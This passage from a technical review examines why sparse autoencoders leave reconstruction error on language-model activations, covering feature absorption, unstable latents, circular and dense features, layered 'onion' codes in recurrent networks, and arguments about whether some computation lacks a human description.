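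This problem is probably harder than the one a language model poses, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the team's main dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B used about one active latent for every 14. But it still undermines the division between missing features and a faulty method. The autoencoders mostly missed rare features, as the previous section's view predicts, yet the dictionaries had room for all of them, so extra width would not necessarily have helped.

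### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong latents

A dictionary can be faulty and still leave no error. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows this for hierarchical features, where one is active only when the other is. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ a perpendicular direction for the word "short". Each feature has strength 1 when present, and the first is always present when the second is.

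The obvious dictionary has one atom along $w_1$ and one along $w_2$, and activates both on "short". There is an alternative. Let the encoder of latent 1 read $w_1 - w_2$, so that it gets $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short", and change the atom of latent 2 from $w_2$ to $w_1 + w_2$. Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly:

| Token | Activation | Strengths with separate atoms | Strengths with absorption |
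|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | $w_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | $w_1 + w_2$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| "table" | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

On "short", the alternative uses one latent instead of two, which lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1. (If every atom must have length 1, latent 2 needs a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is still below 2.) Training therefore favours a dictionary whose "starts with S" latent is inactive on a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the "short" latent has absorbed part of the more general feature.

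They trained autoencoders on four known features and found absorption when one feature depended on another. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, where one Gemma Scope latent detects words starting with S fairly well but does not activate on "short", while a latent for "short" does. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but this effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues add that the measured rates, which reach about 35% on average in some dictionaries, come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds set by hand.

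Absorption contributes nothing to the reconstruction error, so researchers cannot detect it from FVU. It also gets worse as dictionaries get wider and sparser. A wider dictionary can therefore have a lower error but latents that indicate less reliably when a feature is present.

### Random directions that score well

If a small error doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, other tests might. Korznikov and colleagues examined four common ones by comparing ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In the most successful handicapped version, each atom started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it throughout training. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were close:

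| Test | Fully trained | Atoms kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting a latent's activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a named concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for editing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting direction. So even an atom that stays near its random start can partly line up with a real feature. The difference in reconstruction is also larger than it looks, because the unexplained share rises from 15% to 21%.

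Autoencoders whose atoms were fixed did worse on some tests, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing. But they could match the trained version on concept detection, at 0.70. With 73,728 latents, one is likely to correlate with a given concept by chance, so this test is weak evidence of whether training found the right directions.

Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with frozen random atoms did markedly worse than trained ones on a more demanding test. GPT-2 Small can complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with the right name, and researchers know roughly which parts of the model are involved. The test, from Makelov and colleagues, asks whether changing a few latents can have the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a different sentence.

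Shi and colleagues also review work on chess-playing models, where the correct answers are known from the position on the board. Dictionaries trained on such a model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on an untrained copy and 0.98 for simple supervised classifiers. So dictionaries do find real structure, but the usual scores are poor evidence of how much they find.

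### Latents that change between training runs

If a latent matches something in the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from different random starting values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting values. They counted two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

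Removing the unstable latents hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Allowing more active latents raised the share from 5% at $k = 32$ to 12% at $k = 80$, while the error fell. Some of the improvement in reconstruction therefore came with latents that another run would not reproduce.

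Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same subspace, which weakens the support that their instability seems to give the noise view. The autoencoders may be describing the same subspace with different axes. The team tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a shared plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, even though the plane was present in the data.

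The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the subspace of the unstable latents has an effective size of about 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance. Still, an unstable latent can be an arbitrary piece of something present in every run, rather than noise.

Short training can also produce instability. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that when compute was limited, the error could appear to have converged while directions from different runs were barely more alike than random ones. A researcher who stops training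 when the error levels off may have a dictionary whose directions are still largely due to chance.

### Tokens that are difficult for every dictionary

Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries largely fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. If accidents of training caused most of the error, different dictionaries should fail on different tokens. Noise could explain this overlap only if some tokens have much more of it than others, in which case something about those tokens must determine the amount.

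The limit on active latents is a more specific explanation. If a token has more active features than the limit allows, every dictionary with a similar limit will reconstruct it badly. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and suggest that more features are active there. The error on those tokens would then include ordinary features that already have latents, and raising the limit should recover them. According to their formula for GPT-4, however, raising the limit from 32 to 128 lowers the error of a 16-million-latent dictionary only from about 30% of the variance to 23%. Either the difficult tokens have far more than 128 active features, or the limit accounts for only a modest part of the error.

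## The view that the error is structure of the wrong shape for the dictionary

The error could also come from structure that a person could describe, but not as a short sum of separate directions. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week around a circle. A sparse autoencoder can only add up a few fixed directions, so it would have to cover the circle piece by piece. If much of the error comes from mismatches like this, the problem is the form of the description, and a wider dictionary would only split the structure into more pieces.

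### Features that need more than one direction

How much trouble this causes depends on which part of the linear representation hypothesis fails. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah gave two conditions for linear behaviour, addition and scaling. Addition means that the activation for "mardi" in a French sentence is a part for Tuesday plus a part for French. Scaling means that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same thing. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the vector's length tends to track the degree of properties like loudness or redness, but for a property that is simply present or absent, it is closer to the amount of evidence in the input.

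Neither condition limits a feature to one direction. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as

$$x = a\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v) + \text{other features}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions, the angle $\theta$ gives the day and $a$ gives the strength. This feature adds and scales, but it needs a plane. Each particular day still has its own direction within the plane, so researchers can detect "Tuesday", or make a model think of Tuesday, with a single vector. Success with single vectors is therefore evidence that features behave linearly, but not that they are one-dimensional.

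Olah thought that multidimensional features might even make interpretability easier. A failure of addition or scaling would be much more serious. When a layer multiplies a sum of features by a weight matrix $W$, the result is the sum of what it does to each one:

$$W(p + q) = Wp + Wq$$

This lets researchers follow one feature at a time through the model. If a direction's meaning depended on its length or on which other features were present, they could still do the multiplication but would no longer know what each term meant.

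### Telling one feature from two

Any two features span a plane, so finding a plane doesn't show that a model has a two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it in either of two ways. A separable feature splits into statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place. A mixture splits into parts that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

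A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. Knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are nonzero almost everywhere. The definition excludes Gaussian noise, the simplest kind, because it is always separable: however many directions it fills, some rotation makes its coordinates independent.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so the team replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts (how much knowing one tells you about the other) across all rotations. It is zero for independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow band when projected onto a line. The band extends on each side of its centre by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that centre. If two directions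 are equally common and never active together, at least half the points fall in one such band. For points spread evenly around a circle, the share is at most about 22%. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

### Searching for circles among latents

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates, even though each atom in a sparse autoencoder represents a single direction. They reasoned that two atoms spanning a plane would both have to be active for most points in it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder should instead learn many atoms spread around the plane, so that each point is close to one of them. Neighbouring atoms would then have similar directions, so grouping atoms by cosine similarity should bring them together.

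The team divided the latents of a GPT-2 Small autoencoder into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations from its latents alone and scored the result on several planes in which it varied most. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were arranged in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by score, respectively. The team also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, which uses them to compute what day is two days after Monday.

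The circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction tracked intensity, and the circle's radius grew with intensity, so the points lay on a cone. This fits Olah's scaling condition. Olah also suggested that a feature is more naturally multidimensional if intermediate meanings have intermediate positions. For example, midnight on Tuesday would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. In Mistral 7B, the representations of "very early" and "very late" on a given day shift towards the neighbouring days.

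The ranking is weaker support than it looks, because the team had identified the three clusters by eye before scoring them, and the months cluster fell from 28th to 105th when they combined the two scores differently. They could not interpret most of the other high-scoring clusters, and don't know whether interpretable multidimensional features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether this kind of clustering misses them.

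A more basic limitation is that the search examines only what the latents reconstruct. It can show that a dictionary has split a circle among several latents, but it cannot find a circle in the reconstruction error.

### How much error a circle leaves

The error from a circle is easy to calculate. Suppose the points are evenly spread around a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced atoms, of which one can be active at a time. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest atom, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$. The error is then perpendicular to the atom and has length $\sin\varphi$. Since $\varphi$ runs evenly from $-\pi/n$ to $\pi/n$, the mean squared error is

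$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\;d\varphi \;=\; \frac12 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

The circle's variance is 1, so this is also the fraction of variance unexplained:

| Atoms around the circle | Variance unexplained with one active latent |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 7 | 6.4% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

For large $n$, the error is about $3.3/n^2$, so doubling the number of atoms removes three quarters of it.

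If two latents may be active at once, four atoms at the right, top, left and bottom of the circle can reconstruct every point exactly. For example, the point $(0.6, 0.8)$ is 0.6 times the right atom plus 0.8 times the top one. If only one latent may be active, the same four atoms leave an error of 18%.

Which solution training produces depends on the penalty for each active latent. If each one adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the four-atom solution has a loss of $2\lambda$ at almost every point. A dictionary with 24 atoms and one active latent has a loss of $\lambda + 0.006$, which is lower whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.006. An autoencoder with spare atoms will therefore usually break the circle into fragments, and those atoms are then unavailable for rare features. Surfaces with more dimensions need many more fragments. At the spacing of the 24-atom circle, a sphere needs about 180 atoms and still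 has about twice the error.

If a model used only seven points on the circle, one for each day, seven atoms would reconstruct them exactly, with one latent active at a time and no error. But the latents would be labeled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and these labels would not show that the days form a cycle. That information is in the angles between the atoms, which researchers don't look at when they interpret latents one by one.

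So a dictionary can reconstruct a multidimensional feature without error and still describe it badly. For the same reason, finding circles in a model is not evidence that circles make up much of the error. They contribute substantially only if the dictionary has too few atoms for them or if they come in forms with many dimensions.

Fragmentation affects descriptions of computation too. Shi and colleagues report an example in which a transcoder gives each sum its own latent, like an entry in a lookup table. Anyone reading the latents would find a long list of sums and have to work out that the model was adding. Shi and colleagues propose instead using a set of linear maps, each active on only a few inputs, but they call the method preliminary.

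### Latents that are active on many tokens

Some information fits a sparse dictionary poorly because the model uses it on nearly every token, and the training penalty applies each time a latent is active. Even so, trained autoencoders contain latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and some researchers have treated them as training faults and added penalties to remove them.

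Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training causes dense latents. They trained an autoencoder on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the subspace these latents span from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder, which learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. The result was the same for both widths they tried, 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

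Something in that subspace therefore leads autoencoders to learn dense latents, but this does not show that each dense latent is a feature. A dense latent could be a blend of many sparse features. Deleting its subspace would then delete those features too, and the new autoencoder would have nothing to blend. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are such blends.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. A researcher who interprets the latents separately will count two features for what is one axis in the model.

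The team used public Gemma Scope autoencoders to identify what several groups of dense latents do. In the early layers, some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence or paragraph, and others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the". A model can use this information on almost any token. In the last layer, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of every next token that starts with a particular letter. They make up a fifth of the dense latents in that layer, which implies about a hundred in total. Each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so at least ten of the latents active on an average token are dense.

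Another group of latents in the last layer affects how confident the model's predictions are. These latents lie mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores for possible next tokens, but they can change the scores indirectly because the model divides its final activation by its length before computing them. Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 3, which the division would reduce to 1 if there were nothing else. If the model adds a perpendicular part of length 4 that has no direct effect on the scores, the total length is 5, and the first part ends up with length 0.6. The scores move closer together, so the prediction is less certain. Sun and colleagues found a pair of latents that closely tracked the model's uncertainty. Deleting their direction made the model more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling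 fixed.

In the middle layers, the meaning of some dense latents seems to change from one document to the next. One pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The team pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The second model rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 71% when they came from other documents.

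This suggests that the pair tracks which topic is current, whatever the topics are, although Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that it represents a very abstract property with a fixed meaning. If they are right that the pair tracks the current topic, no fixed topic label for either latent can be correct, even if the pair reproduces its share of the activation perfectly.

Like the circles, these latents are part of what autoencoders capture. Dense structure ends up in the error when there is more of it than the limit on active latents allows, as with the evenly spread signals in the previous section. A wider dictionary could add atoms that combine several dense directions, but these atoms would be fragments, like those around a circle. Penalizing dense latents could make the problem worse by moving real structure from the dictionary into the error.

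It is unclear how much of the error has this form. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. An unexplained one might be a blend, a badly chosen axis within a real subspace, or a property nobody has thought to test for.

### Codes in which length carries the meaning

Circles and dense directions can still satisfy Olah's two conditions. The scaling condition fails if one direction means different things at different lengths, as happens with decimal numbers. The number 7.25 stores the digits 7, 2 and 5 in a single quantity, each at a different scale. The 7 is easy to read because it is the largest part. Reading the 5 requires removing the 7 and then the 0.2, and no linear function of 7.25 can do that for every possible set of digits.

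*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code like this in small gated recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory. The researchers trained the networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 possible ones, and then repeat them in order. The memories held 48 to 1,024 numbers, and networks of every size repeated at least 95% of the sequences without a mistake.

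To find out how the memory stored a sequence, the team tried to edit one token in it so that the network would repeat the altered sequence. One type of edit assumed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace, and another that each pair of neighbouring tokens did. A third assumed that a token had the same direction in every position and that only its scale changed. It added the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a learned scale for that position. The accuracy of the edits depended strongly on the size of the memory:

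| Memory size | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair of neighbours | Scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues call the code in the smallest networks an onion representation because the networks decode it by peeling off layers. At each step, the network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives that token as its next input, and subtracts it from the memory, so that the token with the next largest scale dominates.

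The small networks probably use the layered code because they lack space. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction in each of nine positions takes 270 directions, while the layered code needs only 30. Subspaces for single positions start to work well at a memory size of 512, the first size in the table with room for 270 perpendicular directions.

The scale-based edit also works on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone does not establish a layered code. The failure of the other edits on small networks is more informative. The team also trained several decoders to read the memory of the size-64 networks. A linear decoder and a small neural network, both designed to read the whole sequence at once, failed. A decoder that removed one token at a time was about 98% accurate.

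The layered code still satisfies the addition condition, because the memory is a sum of scaled token vectors. It violates the scaling condition, because shortening a token's vector moves the token to a later position instead of weakening it. A dictionary with one atom for each token could reproduce such a memory exactly, but the label on each latent would omit the position. If a token occurred twice, its two strengths would be added into one number.

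Layered codes would also make small errors more important. Take three tokens on perpendicular directions, with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The second and third together make up only 1% of the squared length. A dictionary could therefore explain 99% of the variance and lose two thirds of the sequence. (The trained networks learn their own scales, so the real proportions would differ.)

### Whether large language models have layered codes

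Csordás and colleagues had reason to think that layered codes could arise in transformers, since a large language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream, but they did not test this. They point out that the code suits sequences that a network reads in order or in reverse, and cannot serve as general storage. A transformer also has less need for such a code, because it can use attention to look back at earlier tokens instead of packing them all into one vector.

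No clear example seems to have appeared since. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists only the gated recurrent networks under this type of code. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, a later paper on how networks store sequences, also studies recurrent networks. Most of the survey's counterexamples from language models are circles and spirals, such as a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition in Llama 3 8B and one for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. Lee and colleagues count these as evidence against the claim that every feature is a linear direction, but in Olah's terms they show only that a feature is not one-dimensional.

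Lee and colleagues also discuss facts for which researchers found no linear form. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map can turn the activation for a country into the one for its capital, but no such map works well for companies and their chief executives. The maps tend to exist for pairs that often occur together in the training data. However, this result is about the link between two things, and a model could represent the company and the executive linearly but connect them through something like a lookup table.

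There is some evidence that the length of activations matters in language models. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either rotated the activations of Pythia 410M, a small open model, or changed their length, moving them the same distance in both cases. At a distance of 20–30% of the typical length, rotation increased the prediction loss by 3.76 and rescaling by only 0.70. But on a test of subject-verb agreement, rotation lowered accuracy only from 89.5% to 87.9%, while rescaling lowered it to 69.1%.

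This is very different from a layered code, which depends on the relative scales of different parts of an activation. Rescaling the whole activation leaves these unchanged. Pythia also normalises activations before each sublayer processes them, so rescaling mainly changes the size of the existing sum relative to what later layers add to it. Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with another type of normalisation, which suggests that the effect depends on the architecture.

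A code can also look nonlinear because researchers are testing for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues cite a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A piece's colour depends on both who owns it and whose turn it is, and the model represented ownership directly.

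However, the lack of examples in large language models is only weak evidence that there are none, because the usual tools would probably miss a layered code. Linear probes and edits to subspaces failed on the small recurrent networks, and a sparse autoencoder could detect a token but miss its position. Csordás and colleagues found the code only after two linear explanations had failed. They noticed that the gates controlling how much of each new token enters the memory closed a little further at every step, and they designed an edit for that pattern.

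## The view that part of the computation has no human description

Csordás and colleagues eventually found a short description of the layered code. The most pessimistic view of the error is that part of what a language model computes has no such description. Training rewards a model for predicting text well, not for doing so in steps that people can name. Some steps may be readable anyway, because the problem they solve has a readable solution. On this view, the rest will stay unreadable however good the tools become.

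*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the opposite belief, that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, but adds that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of one. Without an agreed definition, the pessimistic view is hard to state or refute. It also combines three claims that need different evidence: that a model has too many parts to survey, that it has no separable parts, and that its parts match no human concept.

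### Too many parts, no parts, or unfamiliar parts

A model could have too many parts for anyone to survey, even if each one were easy to understand. At a minute per latent, reading the labels of the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 65 years without a break. Interactions between parts add to the work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced one particular token, while complex behaviour extends over long stretches of text. These are limits on human effort, and they apply as much to the part of the activation that a dictionary captures as to the error.

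A more radical claim is that there are no separable parts. Suppose a function has 20 yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, and a coin flip decides the output for each combination of inputs. In general, the only faithful description is the whole table, which has $2^{20}$ (about a million) entries. Most functions are like this, because there are fewer than $2^{n-k}$ descriptions shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one in $2^k$ of all $n$-bit tables can be shortened by more than $k$ bits. For $k = 10$, that is less than one in a thousand.

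A trained model works on text that wasn't in its training data, so it is not a random table, but that doesn't guarantee that all of its computation has a short description. A computation can have a short description even if it has no separable parts. For example, suppose the output is "yes" exactly when an odd number of the 20 inputs are "yes". That rule fits in one sentence, but if each input is a fair coin flip, knowing 19 of them doesn't help you predict the output.

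A model could also have clean, separate parts that match no human concept. This is the least worrying of the three claims, because people can learn new concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for finding concepts that researchers could not have specified beforehand, and note that people may recognize such a concept once they see it. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline. An unlabeled part supports the pessimistic view only if people still cannot understand what it does after seeing how the model uses it.

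### The strong and weak feature hypotheses

The best-known argument against a complete list of features is Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions, and in the strong version, all or nearly all do. Smith thought there was good evidence for the weak version, but he didn't think that finding many such features did much to support the strong one.

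Monosemanticity is the separate assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this assumption and the strong hypothesis are both true, a large enough list of labelled directions would describe the model completely.

Smith's example of a direction without such a meaning is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step five times has to count the repetitions, but the count is not a property of its input or output. If a language model had a latent like this, researchers would find no pattern in the texts that activated it, although someone who knew the procedure the model was running would understand the latent at once.

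Smith argued against the strong hypothesis itself using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but choosing a move on it is as hard as choosing one on the real board. At some point the player must be disposed to move in certain ways without consulting a further representation. Smith applied this to AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it selects a move because a search 200 moves deep gave a better expected result, there may be no place inside the program where anyone could read off that reason.

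This is a good argument against equating a computation with a list of features, but a weaker one for the pessimistic view. People wrote AlphaZero's search procedure and can explain it in a paragraph, though there may be no short explanation for a particular move. Smith used the example to show that tacit computation is possible, and doubted that language models contain a literal tree search. Smith's narrow practical conclusion was that features can help researchers find examples of dangerous behaviour, but checking every feature would not prove a model safe, because some of the computation may be missing from the list.

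One reader replied that researchers cannot use existing techniques to determine whether the strong hypothesis is false or true but with many unintelligible features. Smith answered that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but did not fit the one-direction model, and cited the circles for days and months. Another reader asked whether a transformer's MLPs were already an example. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, and said that the theory of superposition had encouraged researchers to treat anything that features could not explain as something like noise.

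In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said "is wrong", mainly because of a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This objection seems mistaken for explanations that include the connections between features. Researchers can explain a feature for Arabic text through the earlier features that activate it, and those in turn through the input tokens, where the regress ends. The objection does rule out a list of labels as an explanation, but not a diagram that also shows how the features are connected.

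### The argument from failure

A more empirical argument for the pessimistic view is that researchers have spent years improving their dictionaries, but these still leave some of the computation unexplained. They have replaced ReLU with gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs, and widened dictionaries from thousands of latents to tens of millions. On this argument, if the unexplained part had a human description, someone should have found it by now.

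But these attempts were not independent. The new designs changed how an autoencoder chooses its latents and sets their strengths, but they all still described the activation as a short sum of fixed directions. If that form is wrong for part of the activation, they will all fail on that part.

Autoencoders also fail when a human description certainly exists. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial vectors and knew exactly how those vectors were constructed, but the autoencoders still left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained.

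Other forms of description could capture things that a sum of directions leaves out. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) asks whether networks have more structure than a "bag of features", given that most computer programs use much more intricate data structures. Suppose a dictionary's only latents for colours and shapes are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". A red square with a blue circle activates the same four latents as a blue square with a red circle. If the strengths are also the same, the two reconstructions are identical, and any difference between the original activations ends up in the error. The reconstruction then leaves out which colour goes with which shape, even though that information is easy to describe.

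All four views of the error predict that current dictionaries leave a remainder, so the remainder alone does not favour the pessimistic one.

### A simple variable that looked meaningless

Even when an autoencoder captures something, its latents can make a simple variable look incomprehensible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. The name-completion task, also used in the comparison with frozen random atoms, is to predict whichever of two names occurs only once. Earlier research had shown that the model uses the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. This position variable has only two values.

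The team built a simple description of the activations from these variables. For each value of a variable, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then approximately

$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{name to predict}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{position}}$$

By swapping one of these vectors for another, they could change one variable at a time and control the model's answer quite precisely.

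They also trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the same task. At one attention head, a unit of the attention sublayer, the autoencoders consistently split the position variable among many latents, often ten or more. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with the same position value. The groups hardly overlapped, and the sentences in each had nothing else obvious in common. A researcher who had only these latents could easily have concluded that no human could describe what the head was doing.

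The position latents were more similar across runs and datasets than expected by chance, so the splitting does not seem to be an accident of one training run. It could come from the training objective, which also favoured unnecessary latents in the artificial example with two round clouds.

Makelov and colleagues caution that the autoencoder may not have failed, because the best sparse description of the activations may not include the position variable. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether the split latents have different roles. If they do, "position" is only part of the description. Makelov and colleagues also knew which variable to look for, and few variables are this simple. The case shows that a computation can be described even when the latents are meaningless, but it gives little reason to expect a simple description every time.

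Autoencoders can also miss a describable variable because a stronger one is present. The same head represents both names, and removing either one affects the model's answer by a similar amount. With the best settings, however, the autoencoders had a reasonably good latent for 85% of the names to predict and for only 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the names to predict are slightly longer, and when the team shortened them, latents for more of the repeated names appeared.

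### Dictionaries trained on the error

The most direct evidence for the pessimistic view comes from training new autoencoders on the error. Engels and colleagues took a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and split its error into a linear part, which a linear map can predict from the activation, and a nonlinear remainder. The two parts were about the same size. They trained an autoencoder on each part for about 100 million tokens. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the linear error left 54%.

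They then tested 1,000 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, generated an explanation of each latent from passages that strongly activated it, then used only that explanation to predict whether the latent would be active in other passages. For each latent, the test used 70 passages where it was active, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 50 where it was not. The latents trained on the nonlinear error scored about 5 percentage points lower.

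The pessimistic view predicts a gap in this direction, but the support is weak. The explanations worked only 5 points worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, so its latents were still somewhat interpretable. The noise view predicts the same result, since latents fitted to noise would also reconstruct badly and have poor explanations. The comparison also covers only one dictionary at one layer of one model.

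It is also unclear what 5 points on this kind of test mean. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings, autoencoders got similar scores whether the language model was trained or was untrained, with random weights. Human judgement can also mislead. Shi and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an early language model, in which annotators saw a pattern in the top examples for 80% of the model's coordinates and for 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

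A low score does not prove that a latent has no description. The test measures whether a description of the input text predicts the latent's activity, so a loop counter would fail it despite being easy to describe. Current explanations are also poor for ordinary latents. EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* reports that they identify fewer than half of the latents active in an arbitrary context. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from how researchers write and test explanations, whether or not the latent comes from the error.

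### Evidence that would support the view

Testing this view properly requires a measure of how good a description is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes judging an explanation by its faithfulness to the model and its complexity. A copy of the weights is perfectly faithful but far too complex, while a one-word label is simple but not faithful enough. In these terms, the view is that for some computations, every faithful description is too complex for a person to follow.

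Finding a short, faithful description of a given computation would refute this view for that computation, but however many times researchers fail to find one, they can't prove that none exists. No algorithm can find the shortest description of every object, so researchers know only the shortest one found so far. The best evidence they can collect for the view is failures that other explanations would not predict.

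A case for this view would have to start with a part of the error that the model has been shown to use, since that part is unlikely to be noise. Several kinds of description, including curves, relations between features and step-by-step procedures, would then have to fail on it. The methods used to look for these descriptions would also have to succeed on artificial networks of similar difficulty whose workings researchers already know. Otherwise the failure could be due to the methods, as it was with the artificial vectors.

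It would also help to measure how the description grows as researchers test more inputs. A rule stays the same length, while the coin-flip table needs a new entry for each input. Steady growth would be evidence against a short rule, but a long list of facts grows the same way, and each fact may be easy to understand. Researchers would therefore also have to check whether people can use individual entries to predict what the model does.

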